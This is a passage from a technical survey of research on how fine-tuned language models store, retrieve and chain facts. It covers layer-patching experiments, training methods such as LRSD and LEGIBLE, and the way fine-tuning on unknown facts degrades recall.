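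All these changes took place when the model answered. In a final experiment, Jang and colleagues changed the context state only during training. They trained the model on the same statements about the new countries, but for most of them they shifted its context state towards the one produced by a list entry, a "Capital of X:" entry or a question. They calculated these shifts from the first-stage countries. When they tested the trained model without any shift, its accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 94.3%, compared with 2.4% after ordinary training and 10.0% after training with random shifts of the same size.

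The researchers had not used "The capital of X:" to calculate the shifts, though it ends in a colon like all three forms they did use. The improvement probably occurred because the later layers learned to produce the capital from a wider range of context states, including those that follow a colon. Since the training sentences stayed the same, the result shows that the model's internal state while it learns a fact partly determines which requests can later retrieve it.

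### How far these results extend

The same contrast appeared in other small models, but Qwen2.5 started from a much better position.

| Model | List form, practised statements only | List form, practised five forms | "The capital of X:", no shift in training | The same, random shift | The same, shift towards other forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 410 million | 0% | 97.7% | 2.4% | 10.0% | 94.3% |
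| Pythia, 1.4 billion | 4.0% | 99.7% | 26.6% | 33.2% | 90.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 4.8% | 99.7% | 12.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 60.3% | 99.7% | 48.2% | 72.2% | 99.3% |

Qwen2.5 could answer most list requests without practice in the experiment, presumably because its pretraining had prepared it for them. Its context state also had less control over the answer. Putting the list request's state into the trained form left 55.0% of Qwen2.5's answers correct, compared with 2.3% for the smaller Pythia model. Even a random shift during training helped Qwen2.5 considerably.

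A large commercial model has been trained on a wide variety of lists, questions and instructions, so a colon in the prompt should rarely stop it from recalling a fact. Yet GPT-4o failed most of the reworded questions about invented people in FineTuneBench. Its developers had trained it extensively to answer questions, so insufficient general training probably isn't the cause. Fine-tuning may have tied the new facts to one wording, but nobody has tested GPT-4o's hidden states to check.

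The facts were also very simple, each a short sentence with a fixed pattern, and in the main experiments the first token was enough to identify a capital. Jang and colleagues computed the loss on every token and mixed the facts into ordinary text, which differs from typical SFT on question-answer pairs. They tested direct recall, so their results do not explain why models fail questions that require chaining facts together.

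The models failed on the biographies and the capitals for different reasons. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had not properly linked the employer to the person's name, and training on questions could not create that link for people the questions did not cover. Pythia had already linked the country to its capital, so one change at the end of the request could restore the answer.

This may also be why the memorised pairs in Wu and colleagues' experiments were so easy to connect to ordinary questions afterwards. The training text contained only a name, a meaningless token and the answer, so the model could not rely on other details about the person instead of the name. Given the name without the token, the model at first assigned almost no probability to the right answer, but after brief practice with questions it could recall most of the pairs. A model can therefore learn to recall a fact after it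 has stored it, provided it stored the fact in a suitable way.

### Why a few examples can be enough

Several theoretical papers explain how training on some facts can make others easier to recall. They study transformers, the type of network behind current language models, with only one or two layers so that the effect of training can be worked out.

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, studied a model that learns each fact with one or more equivalent phrases, such as "was born in" and "hails from". Fine-tuning then introduces a question format that contains none of these phrases. They prove that the format can come to trigger what the model learned about a phrase, so the model can also recall facts outside the fine-tuning data. This requires the fine-tuning facts to cover enough of the phrases.

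A calculation shows why variety helps. Suppose there are 50 phrases and the fine-tuning data contain ten facts. If the model learned every fact with one randomly chosen phrase, another fact has an 18% chance of sharing its phrase with at least one of the ten. If it learned every fact with five randomly chosen phrases, the chance that the other fact shares a phrase with at least one of the ten is 99.6%.

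In the biography experiment, however, the missing link to the person's name better explains the 9.7%. Coverage does not explain it, because Allen-Zhu and Li used about 50 sentence patterns for each detail, and questions about 50,000 people would have covered all of them many times.

In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) examined prompts that indicate the kind of fact requested only through examples. A prompt might pair Niagara Falls with Canada and the Colosseum with Italy, then end with the Parthenon. To answer "Greece", the model has to infer from the examples that the answer should be a country, then recall the Parthenon's country from its weights.

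In one experiment, a two-layer model learned facts about 256 subjects, with eight attributes each, from artificial sequences in which the tokens before an attribute indicated its type. Its accuracy was close to zero when a prompt gave only pairs of subjects and attributes. After fine-tuning on such pairs for half of the subjects, it could also answer for the other half. The fine-tuning data did not include the facts about the other half, so fine-tuning must have taught the model a new way to retrieve these facts.

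Vasudeva and colleagues worked out how this could happen in a simpler one-layer model. One part of the network raises the score of every attribute of the requested type, and another lowers the score of every attribute that does not belong to the subject. In the example, Greece is a country and an attribute of the Parthenon, so its score is 1 + 0 = 1. Italy gets 1 − 1 = 0, the year the Parthenon was built gets 0 + 0 = 0, and the year the Colosseum was built gets 0 − 1 = −1.

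Fine-tuning leaves the stored links between subjects and attributes unchanged and only has to teach the first part to identify the type from the examples. In the mathematical analysis, one or two updates to each relevant weight matrix are enough. But those updates use the average over all possible fine-tuning sequences, so developers can learn little from the result about how much data they would need.

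Huang, Nichani and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers*, studied the amount of data. In their version of the task, the prompt gives two pairs and then a third name, for example Einstein with Germany, Newton with England, and then Marie Curie. The model first outputs the relation, nationality, and then the answer, Poland.

The difficulty is that the model has to keep the pairs apart. Let v₁ and v₂ be the weights it places on Einstein and Germany, and v₃ and v₄ those on Newton and England. Some other relation might link Einstein to England and Newton to Germany. In the simplest case that Huang and colleagues analyse, the right relation's score exceeds that of the swapped one by an amount proportional to

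(v₁ − v₃)(v₂ − v₄).

If all four weights are 0.25, the product is zero and the model can't tell the two relations apart. If the weights are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the product is 0.09 and the right relation wins. Training first brings the model close to equal weights, and a small random change then lets it start to favour one pair.

The model needs very little data because it only has to learn where to look. Huang and colleagues prove that the required number of training sequences grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts. In their experiments, eight sequences were often enough for the model to learn to identify the relation.

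The proof relies on favorable conditions. The training data label the relation in every example, and without that label the restricted model in the proof could not get more than a third of the answers right. Huang and colleagues also built the model's memory by hand, so that any two parts of a fact retrieve the third. Such a memory has no reversal curse, and it already contains the link from name to fact that was missing in the biography experiment. The result therefore shows how little it takes for a model to learn to retrieve well-stored facts, but it does not apply to facts stored badly during training.

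## Where a stored fact sits in the network and what can reach it

In the experiments on invented capitals, whether a request could retrieve a stored fact depended on the hidden state just before the answer. When a question chains two facts, it also matters which layers hold each fact, because the model has to retrieve the first early enough to use it in looking up the second.

### How a model answers in two steps

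In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced this process in six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters, using facts from pretraining. To complete one of their prompts, "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", a model has to get from the song to John Lennon, and from Lennon to Yoko Ono. They discarded prompts that a model could complete by association, for example if it also gave Yoko Ono as "the spouse of Imagine".

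To find out what a hidden state contained, they copied it into a second prompt, which described Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung and ended with a placeholder. The copied state replaced the placeholder's hidden state. If the model then described John Lennon, the copied state contained information about him.

In the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which has 32 layers, Lennon typically became readable at the word "Imagine" around layer 9. This information reached the last word of the prompt, "is", in the middle layers, and Yoko Ono became readable there around layer 13 or 14.

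A model runs through its layers once, in order, and each layer has its own weights. A fact stored only in the first ten layers therefore can't be looked up at layer 15. If a question requires looking up one fact to find a second, and the first lookup finishes late, the remaining layers may be too few to retrieve the second fact, or may not store it.

Biran and colleagues found some signs of such delays when a model could produce both facts separately but failed to combine them. In Llama 3 8B, the linking entity became readable three layers later in these cases than in successful ones. In two of the six models, however, it became readable slightly earlier in the failed cases.

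They then took a state from a later layer, put it back at an earlier layer on the same token, and let the model continue, so the state went through some of the layers a second time. Depending on the model and the token, this corrected 32 to 66% of the failed questions for at least one pair of layers. The pair that worked differed between questions, so Biran and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic rather than a way to run a model.

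The later layers could lack the second fact because of how models learn single facts. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained 8-layer models from scratch in a set-up based on the grokking experiments of Wang and colleagues. After long training, the models began to use reserved facts as the first step of a chaining question, but never as the second.

For questions about a single fact, the lower layers had retrieved the answer by layer 5, and the upper layers only turned it into an output token. Zhang and colleagues checked this by fitting a linear map from the state at layer 5 to the state at the top. The map fit almost perfectly for single facts and clearly worse for questions that required chaining facts. Training on single facts therefore did little to store those facts in the upper layers.

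Next, the researchers trained only the upper layers on the reserved facts, presenting each entity and relation as hidden states instead of tokens. Accuracy rose substantially on the chaining questions the model had failed, although this training included no chaining questions. This is good evidence for the explanation, at least in small models trained on symbols.

### Copying a state between layers

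Dai and colleagues adapted patching to injected facts in a procedure called self-patching. In their embryo example, the model has to get from the embryo to IGFBP3, and then from IGFBP3 to mecasermin.

1. Run the model on the chaining question and save the hidden states of the starting entity, "embryo", at every layer.
2. Run the same question again, but at layer j replace the state of "embryo" with the one saved from layer i.
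3. Let the remaining layers finish the computation, and score the answer.
4. Repeat this for every pair of layers, and for checkpoints saved during training.

The scores form a grid with one cell for each pair of layers, i and j. Nothing changes on the diagonal, where i equals j, so those cells show the model's unaided performance. A success in any other cell means that the model computed a useful state at layer i but needed it at layer j. The method doesn't require a successful run to copy from, so it can be applied to questions the model always gets wrong.

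In runs that trained a model on the facts behind one question, patching rarely helped before the model had memorised those facts. Successful cells then appeared away from the diagonal. In some runs they spread to the diagonal and the model began to answer without patching, while in others they stopped spreading before they reached it.

Dai and colleagues counted how often this happened in runs that eventually succeeded. At the epoch of memorisation, at least one patch already made the right answer the model's first choice in 73% of 26 runs with Llama 3.1 8B and 63% of 43 runs with Qwen2.5 7B. Without patching, the right answer was the first choice in 12% and 5% of runs, respectively.

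Under the knowledge–circuit misalignment hypothesis, fine-tuning first stores a fact in layers where it supports direct recall, often very early or very late ones, while multi-step answers depend on the middle layers. Once the model recites the fact, the gradient becomes too small to move the fact to other layers.

They also patched models that had learned 1,000 facts at once. With the best patch for each question, chaining accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. The smallest relative increase was 2.2-fold, from 8.2% to 18.2%, for Llama 3.2 1B on the academic facts. The largest was 6.2-fold, from 4.6% to 28.6%, for Qwen2.5 1.5B on the same dataset.

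The most effective patches took states from two groups of layers, one early and one late, and put them into the middle of the network. Patches into the last layers never helped, probably because the computation had already moved to the final token. The early group doesn't fit the idea that the first step merely finishes too late, because moving an early state up to the middle skips layers and so gives the model less processing.

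### What the best patch proves

A patch also disturbs the network, which can produce a right answer by chance. To control for this, Dai and colleagues inserted the state of an entity from another, randomly chosen question. The table gives chaining accuracy on the biomedical facts.

| Model | No patch | Unrelated entity's state | Own state from another layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 7.8% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
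| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 11.4% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 12.4% | 19.4% | 50.4% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 12.6% | 20.7% | 40.4% |

The last two columns differ in the number of attempts allowed as well as the content of the state. In the last column, a question counts as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model has 36 layers, so each question gets 1,296 attempts, 36 of which change nothing. The control puts the unrelated state into the same layer it came from, which allows only 36 attempts.

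A rough calculation shows that this could matter. The unrelated states fixed about 7.9% of the questions that this model failed. If the 36 attempts were independent, each would have a 0.23% chance of success, and 1,260 such attempts would fix 94% of the failures, compared with the 48% that self-patching fixed.

Attempts at neighbouring layers are far from independent, so the success rate from luck alone would be much lower than 94%. But the calculation shows that the control can't rule out a large contribution from the wider search. A fair control would try the unrelated state at all 1,296 pairs of layers. Another option is to choose one pair on half of the questions and test it on the other half.

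Other results suggest that luck is unlikely to explain the whole gain. In about 500 runs where Qwen2.5 7B had memorised its facts but never answered the chaining question, patching the starting entity recovered 64% of the answers, while patching a random token recovered 14%. If the search was equally wide in both cases, the position of the patch matters.

Dai and colleagues also inserted the entity's state from the training question into the chaining question. The layer pairs' success rates were similar to those from ordinary self-patching, with a correlation of 0.80. The model therefore already forms a useful state when it answers the training question. Neither result shows how well an unrelated entity's state would work at the same position with the full search.

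It is also uncertain why a successful patch works. Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that replacing a state deletes whatever the earlier layers had put there. A patch from an early layer to a middle one might work by supplying a missing fact or by removing something misleading, such as a strong tendency to answer "IGFBP3".

### Training two layers to agree

If the hypothesis is right, a developer should be able to move the fact during training instead of patching the finished model. Dai and colleagues tried this with layer-wise representation self-distillation (LRSD), which adds a second term to the usual loss on the answer:

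loss = answer loss + λ · (1/|T|) Σ_i ‖m_i − s_i‖² / ‖s_i‖².

The sum runs over the tokens T of the entity in the training question. For each token i, m_i is its hidden state at a middle layer and s_i is its hidden state at a later layer. Training treats s_i as a fixed target, so this term changes only the layers up to the middle one. The weight λ sets how strongly the term counts.

Dai and colleagues trained models with LoRA on 1,000 biomedical facts, without chaining questions, while making the hidden state halfway up the network more like the one at three quarters of the way up. They tested the models without patches. The table shows chaining accuracy averaged over three runs and the last part of training.

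| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 8.5% | 11.6% | 16.6% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 9.6% | 13.8% | 18.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 8.9% | 9.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 13.2% | 14.8% | 15.7% |

LRSD beat ordinary fine-tuning in every paired run, and the models still recited about 98 to 99% of the facts. Accuracy nearly doubled for Qwen but rose by only two or three points for Llama. Even the best model got more than 80% of the chaining questions wrong. These gains don't depend on picking the best layers for each question, as the self-patching results do.

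Dai and colleagues chose the pair of layers in pilot runs on Qwen2.5 3B. Pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised accuracy from 10.2 to 15.3%, and pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. If the method worked by bringing late information forward, the second version should not have helped. Making the layers more alike may help in either direction, but only up to a point, since pulling layer 18 towards layer 9 stopped the model from memorising most of its facts.

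With λ = 1, the two aligned states also became almost identical on the chaining questions. The squared distance between them, relative to the size of the later state, fell from between 0.34 and 0.71 to about 0.001. Closing this gap between the two layers fixed only a small share of the failures, which suggests that the gap was not the main obstacle.

Training can also reduce this distance without moving any fact. Each layer adds its result to the state it receives, so the later state is the middle state plus the additions in between. If the middle state grows large enough, those additions become relatively small and the two states look alike. LRSD does improve these models, but its success is weaker evidence of where facts sit than the name of the hypothesis implies.

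### Early and late copies of a fact

Another way to locate a fact is to control which weights fine-tuning can change. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*, using OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. (A different Feng wrote *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*.) Each of their questions combined an injected fact with one the model knew from pretraining.

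In one dataset, the new fact was the first step in the reasoning. The model learned that John Doe lives in Tokyo and then had to say what language people speak in his city. In the other, the new fact was the second step. The model learned that John Doe is the mayor of Tokyo and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

Feng and colleagues measured the right answer's rank among 20 options, counting from 0, so a perfect score is 0 and guessing averages about 9.5. The table shows the average rank on these questions after fine-tuning with some layers frozen.

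| Frozen layers | New fact comes first | New fact comes second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |
| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.25 | 9.50 |

In the first three rows, the model recalled the new facts themselves perfectly. Direct recall therefore doesn't show whether a fact is in the right layers for a particular step. Forcing the facts into the last eight layers even improved their use as a second step, from 1.80 to 0.50.

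A developer who teaches a model that Marta Oduya wrote *The Glass Ferry* can't know whether a question will use that fact as a first step or a later one. The model needs the fact early in the network to answer where the book's author was born, but late in the network to answer who wrote the novel that won a certain prize, because it has to identify the novel first. Feng and colleagues conclude that an edited fact should go into every part of the network.

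Ordinary fine-tuning spread the facts across layers, though unevenly. Restoring the original weights of the last eight layers after training barely reduced direct recall. Restoring the first 24 layers reduced it much more, especially for the facts about where people live, so the new facts in this model were not stored mainly near the output.

Nief and colleagues looked for the same division across the tokens of a sentence. They fine-tuned four small open models on invented films, many of them with real actors, and then ran each pretrained model with the fine-tuned weights swapped in at only some tokens. This avoids the problem with patching because it leaves the earlier computation in place.

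Fine-tuned weights at just two token positions were enough to restore most of the fine-tuned model's performance, measured by whether the right name was among the model's five most likely next tokens. One position was the first actor's name, where the model could attach the new fact as it read the name. The other was the last token before the answer, where the final layers' feedforward networks, which process each token's state separately, helped retrieve the fact. Fine-tuned weights at all the other tokens restored almost nothing.

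For some models and sentences, one of the two positions was enough. A model that relies on the last token can recite a fact well, but it retrieves the fact just before answering, which is too late for the first step of a chaining question. Nief and colleagues tested only direct recall, so this explanation of chaining failures remains an inference.

### A word to output or an entity to use

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, gives a rival account of the same failure. In one example, a model learns that a person is now a citizen of Japan, and has to name the head of state of the country she is a citizen of. According to Shi, fine-tuning teaches the model to output the word "Japan", but the phrase "the country she is a citizen of" does not acquire the hidden state that the name "Japan" would produce, which the model needs to find the head of state.

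Shi tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 213 questions of this kind, each with its own short LoRA run. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered 30% correctly. Without fine-tuning, they answered 51 to 54% of the same chains correctly with the original facts. In a quarter to a half of their errors, the models fine-tuned in ordinary ways gave the answer to the first step.

In Qwen2.5 7B, Shi compared the state at the end of the descriptive phrase with the states of the old and new entities. After fine-tuning, the state at layer 24, where the second step finishes using it, was closer to the old entity's state in 62% of the questions. The model recalled the new facts almost perfectly.

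Shi then replaced that state at one middle layer with the original model's state for the new entity. On sentence-completion questions, the fine-tuned models' accuracy rose from 21–28% to 35–55%. Inserting the state for the old entity or an unrelated one gave an accuracy of at most 20%.

This comparison has the control that self-patching lacks, because only the content of the inserted state changes. But Shi's patch also gives the model the answer to the first step, so it shows that the model can still carry out the second step, but not that the fine-tuned model already had a suitable state at another layer.

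Shi's training method, LEGIBLE, resembles LRSD but has a different target. It moves the state at the end of the phrase towards the original model's state for the new entity, and keeps the states for a few other people unchanged. With this method the models answered 62 to 71% of the questions, more than they had answered with their original facts.

In the same tests, LRSD did worse than ordinary fine-tuning.

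| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | LRSD | LEGIBLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 30% | 23% | 71% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 30% | 11% | 62% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 30% | 25% | 63% |

LRSD also damaged other knowledge. After training on a single fact, Llama 3 answered correctly on only 7% of the unrelated facts it had known before, compared with 65% after ordinary fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues had checked whether their models retained the injected facts, which would not reveal such damage.

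The comparison was a hard test for LRSD. Its designers tested it on smaller models that learned 1,000 new facts together, whereas Shi taught one fact at a time, and each fact contradicted something the model had already learned. Shi also had a competing method to promote. Even so, LRSD is not ready for general use, because it improved chaining in one setting and reduced it in the other.

LEGIBLE is also limited because it requires the original model to have a useful state for the linking entity, which exists for Japan but not for someone like Marta Oduya. It could help a model use the fact that Oduya was born in Mombasa, but it offers no obvious target for linking *The Glass Ferry* to Oduya.

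### How pretraining could prepare a model for new facts

OLMo could answer questions that required chaining a new fact with another, even though it had never practised such questions, so something in pretraining must have prepared it. Feng and colleagues call this preparation extractive structures, and divide the network components involved into three groups. Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Upstream components process the question into a form that triggers the stored fact. Downstream components turn the result into an answer, for instance by getting from Tokyo to Japanese.

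To find the informative components, they gave one part of the pretrained model its fine-tuned weights and left everything else alone. The score for a component C is

I_C = R(with C's fine-tuned weights) − R(original model),

where R is the log-probability of the right answer. In practice they estimated these scores from gradients instead of testing every component. When the new fact came first, the highest scores were in the early and middle layers at the person's name. When it came second, they were in the late layers at the last token. This matches the route that Biran and colleagues found for facts from pretraining.

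Feng and colleagues propose that a model develops extractive structures when it is trained on a consequence of a fact it has already learned. Suppose a model has learned where someone lives, and is then trained on a statement about what language that person's neighbours speak. It can memorise the statement separately or learn to derive it from where the person lives. If the model is trained on the consequence before the fact, it has no stored fact from which to derive the consequence.

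The researchers tested this with two made-up relations. They assigned the tiger to Tokyo, so "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". OLMo trained on such pairs for 80 people, then learned only the "dax" facts for 20 others. It inferred the new people's animals much better if it had seen the first 80 people's "dax" facts before their consequences, or mixed with them, than if it had seen all the consequences first.

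Jiang and colleagues had found that the opposite order worked better, with practice questions before the articles that answer them. But those articles stated the answers directly, so the model didn't have to derive anything.

A second experiment moved the learned skill between models. The researchers took the change in weights that came from training on the consequences after the facts, and added it to a model that had learned different facts about the same people:

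W_new = W_other facts + (W_facts then consequences − W_facts).

The average rank of the correct consequences of the different facts improved from 9.13 to 1.13. Adding the weight change from a model trained only on the consequences left it at 8.38. So the first weight change must have included a general way of getting from a city to its animal. It also included some memorised answers, since the consequences of the original facts improved too, from 8.55 to 3.30.

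These are the most direct experiments on what prepares a model to use a new fact, but success depended heavily on the training settings. At a learning rate of 0.00001 instead of 0.000003, OLMo learned the facts equally well but inferred much less from them. The effects were weaker in Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B, and all three were worse at using a new fact as the second step of an inference than as the first.

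The task was also easier than Dai and colleagues' chaining questions. The models had few facts to learn, already knew one of the two facts in each question, and only had to rank the right answer highly among 20 options. These differences may explain much of the gap between the nearly perfect ranks on this task and the accuracies of around 10% on the chaining questions.

### Active and inert facts

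Pretraining also leaves some facts better able to support new learning than others. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, call a fact active if the model can build on it when learning something new, and inert if the model can recall it but not build on it in a given task.

In one experiment, researchers made new relations by relabelling old ones, such as by giving each continent an animal at random, so that Europe became "crab" and Asia "zebra". They fine-tuned a model to say that the emblem of Paris in a fictional novel shows a crab, using data that did not mention continents. They then tested whether the model would also choose the crab for Munich, which was not in that data. Because the animals were arbitrary, the model could succeed only by using something it already knew about the two cities.

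The researchers repeated this for 70 relations in each of eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, but its performance on new subjects varied greatly between relations.

Before fine-tuning, they had measured how easily a linear probe could read the original answer from the model's hidden state at the subject's name. The probe reduces the state to 16 numbers z and computes

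probabilities of the answers = softmax(Wz + b),

where softmax is the formula that turns logits into probabilities. W and b are fitted on some of the subjects and tested on others. The answer is linearly readable if weighted sums of these numbers are enough to identify it. The researchers compared this with recall, the model's own accuracy when asked for the original fact.

| Predictor | Correlation with success on new subjects | Correlation with the other predictor held constant |
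|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

Across the eleven models, linear readability still correlated at 0.70 to 0.82 after the researchers controlled jointly for recall, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large pretraining corpus. Replacing the animals with words from thirteen other categories made almost no difference in the one model where they tried it.

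If a fine-tuned model first recalled that Munich is in Europe and then mapped Europe to "crab", its success should depend largely on its recall of continents. The weaker correlation for recall suggests a more direct route from the hidden state of "Munich" to the new label. The errors also support this. When Mehri and Schütze translated wrong labels back into the original answers, the probe's top three choices accounted for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers. The pretrained model's top three choices accounted for 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

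Part of the strong correlation follows from the experiment's design. Relabelling renames the groups but keeps the same subjects in each, so the probe and the fine-tuned model learn to sort the same subjects into the same groups from the same starting states. The probe is therefore close to a small-scale version of the fine-tuning. It can predict, with little compute, which relations will generalise, but this doesn't prove that linear readability causes the generalisation. Testing that would require making a relation more readable without changing anything else.

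The measure also required at least five subjects for each answer, so it applies only to relations in which many subjects share an answer. Marta Oduya's authorship of *The Glass Ferry* is not shared in this way, so a probe could not show whether that fact is active or inert.

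## How fine-tuning can block facts learned in pretraining

SFT can also keep a model from using facts that it learned in pretraining and that do not appear in the fine-tuning data, such as who wrote *Persuasion*. In a 2023 talk, the AI researcher John Schulman suggested that when developers train a model on facts it does not have, they reward it for answering without any basis, and it may then do the same on other questions.

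### Sorting facts by how well the model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on PaLM 2-S, a medium-sized Google model. They turned facts from Wikidata into questions such as "Where is Paris located?" and asked each question with ten different sets of four worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

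| Category | Most likely answer | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | Not considered | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | Not considered | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on test questions about other facts usually peaked after 5 to 10 epochs, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown examples from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 epochs, when the model had memorised all its training examples, its test accuracy was lower the more unknown facts the data had included.

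A simple formula described the pattern well:

test accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · (K/N) − 8.3 · (U/N).

N is the number of training examples, and K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far. For a dataset that is half known and half unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known examples and 36.4% when it has learned all of them. On relations that did not appear in the training data, the two coefficients shrank to 3.2 and −3.0. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places can therefore make a model's answers about who founded a company slightly less accurate.

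Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on one category at a time.

| Training facts | All test questions, best epoch | All test questions, 50 epochs | Highly known test facts, best epoch | Highly known test facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Maybe known | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Weakly known | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
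| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

After long training on unknown facts alone, the model failed 44% of the questions it had previously answered correctly with every set of examples. The best training data were facts the model knew imperfectly. Training on highly known facts left it worse at recalling facts it knew less well.

### Learning to ignore the subject

Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) argue in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction* that training a model on facts it saw in pretraining but stored poorly can teach it to ignore the subject of a question and give a plausible generic answer.

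Their theory concerns a one-layer transformer and a prompt of two tokens, a subject such as a person's name and a question token that asks for, say, an occupation. Attention weights determine how much each token contributes to the answer. If the model puts weight A on the subject and 1 − A on the question token, the score of answer k is

score(k) = A · v_s(k) + (1 − A) · v_q(k),

where v_s(k) is the score that the subject alone would give to k, and v_q(k) is the score from the question token alone. The subject's score for the right answer measures how well the model has stored the fact. Ghosal and colleagues call it the fact's salience.

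Suppose the person is a botanist. The name gives "botanist" a score of 4 and "actor" 0. The question token gives "botanist" 0 and "actor" 2, because many people in the data are actors. With equal weights of 0.5, "botanist" wins by 2 to 1. If the weight on the name falls to 0.3 and the weight on the question token rises to 0.7, "actor" wins by 1.4 to 1.2, although the link between the name and "botanist" is still in the model's parameters. For a better-known botanist whose name gives the right answer a score of 10, "botanist" would still win after the same change, by 3 to 1.4.

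The theorem describes when fine-tuning causes such a change. As in the earlier calculation of the loss gradient, let p_k be the predicted probability of answer k, and let t_k be 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others. Define

R_s = Σ_k (t_k − p_k) · v_s(k) and R_q = Σ_k (t_k − p_k) · v_q(k).

R_s and R_q measure how much the model's answer would improve if it attended more to the subject or to the question token, respectively. A training step raises attention to the subject if R_s is larger and lowers it if R_q is larger. R_s is small for a poorly stored fact, because the subject's name does little to favour the right answer. The question token also occurs in every other question about occupations, so a step that lowers attention to this subject also lowers attention to the subjects of those questions, including ones whose facts the model has stored well.

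To test the theory in a 7-billion-parameter model, Ghosal and colleagues collected questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor". They split the questions by how popular the subject was on Wikipedia, so one half included a question about which country Chrysler is in and the other included the same question about the far more obscure Robinson. Both halves had the same mix of question types and answers. The test questions had other answers, so a model that had only learned to say "actor" would fail. Accuracy rose from 20.1% without fine-tuning to 44.5% after training on the popular half and 37.4% after training on the obscure half.

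The model trained on obscure subjects also attended less to the subject's name, as the theory predicts. This doesn't prove that the lower attention caused its extra errors, but the pattern of errors is further evidence. The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test questions. The model trained on obscure subjects did worse on less popular ones, where, according to the theory, a small loss of attention is enough to change the answer.

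These results are compatible with Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on the best-known facts is second best. They seem to favour training on the best-known facts, but the popular half of a dataset probably contains many facts that the model knows only partly.

### Lost answers and rejected answers

The models compared in these experiments were all trained on short answers like those the test required. SFT for practical purposes often teaches a different format, so a correct answer may be marked wrong. For example, Llama 3.1 8B's exact-match accuracy on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA fell by 21 points after medical fine-tuning by Chen and colleagues. Each training answer gave the correct exam option followed by an explanation. A model trained this way may answer a trivia question with the right name and then add an explanation, which exact match counts as an error.

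A more lenient measure called F1, which gives partial credit for shared words, fell less, from 71.0 to 56.6%. The contrast was greater in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, whose exact-match score fell from 30.6 to 1.0%, which would suggest it had lost almost all its knowledge, but whose F1 score was still 13.6%. Chen and colleagues also found that Llama ranked the first token of the right answer highest about as often after fine-tuning as before, so much of the damage must come later in the answer.

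Format or wordiness explained 232 of the 300 lost answers in the sample. The other 68 included wrong names, refusals and correct answers that the grader had rejected for other reasons. If the sample is typical, wrong or missing answers account for at most about five of the 21 points that Llama lost. The prompt with four worked examples recovered 270 of the 300, so it must have fixed at least 38 of those 68. In the recovered cases where the first answer had been wrong, the model still had the fact but could not recall it when asked the plain question. A different prompt might also recover some of the remaining 30. Large commercial models also fail to recall facts they have stored, as a later section describes.

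Medical training sometimes made models worse at recognizing correct answers. Llama's score on non-medical multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 64.8% to 65.5%. But on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions and also supplies the possible answers, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 64.8% to 49.0% and the 3-billion-parameter version fell from 58.7% to 45.9%. Wordiness and formatting don't explain these drops, because the models did not have to write an answer.

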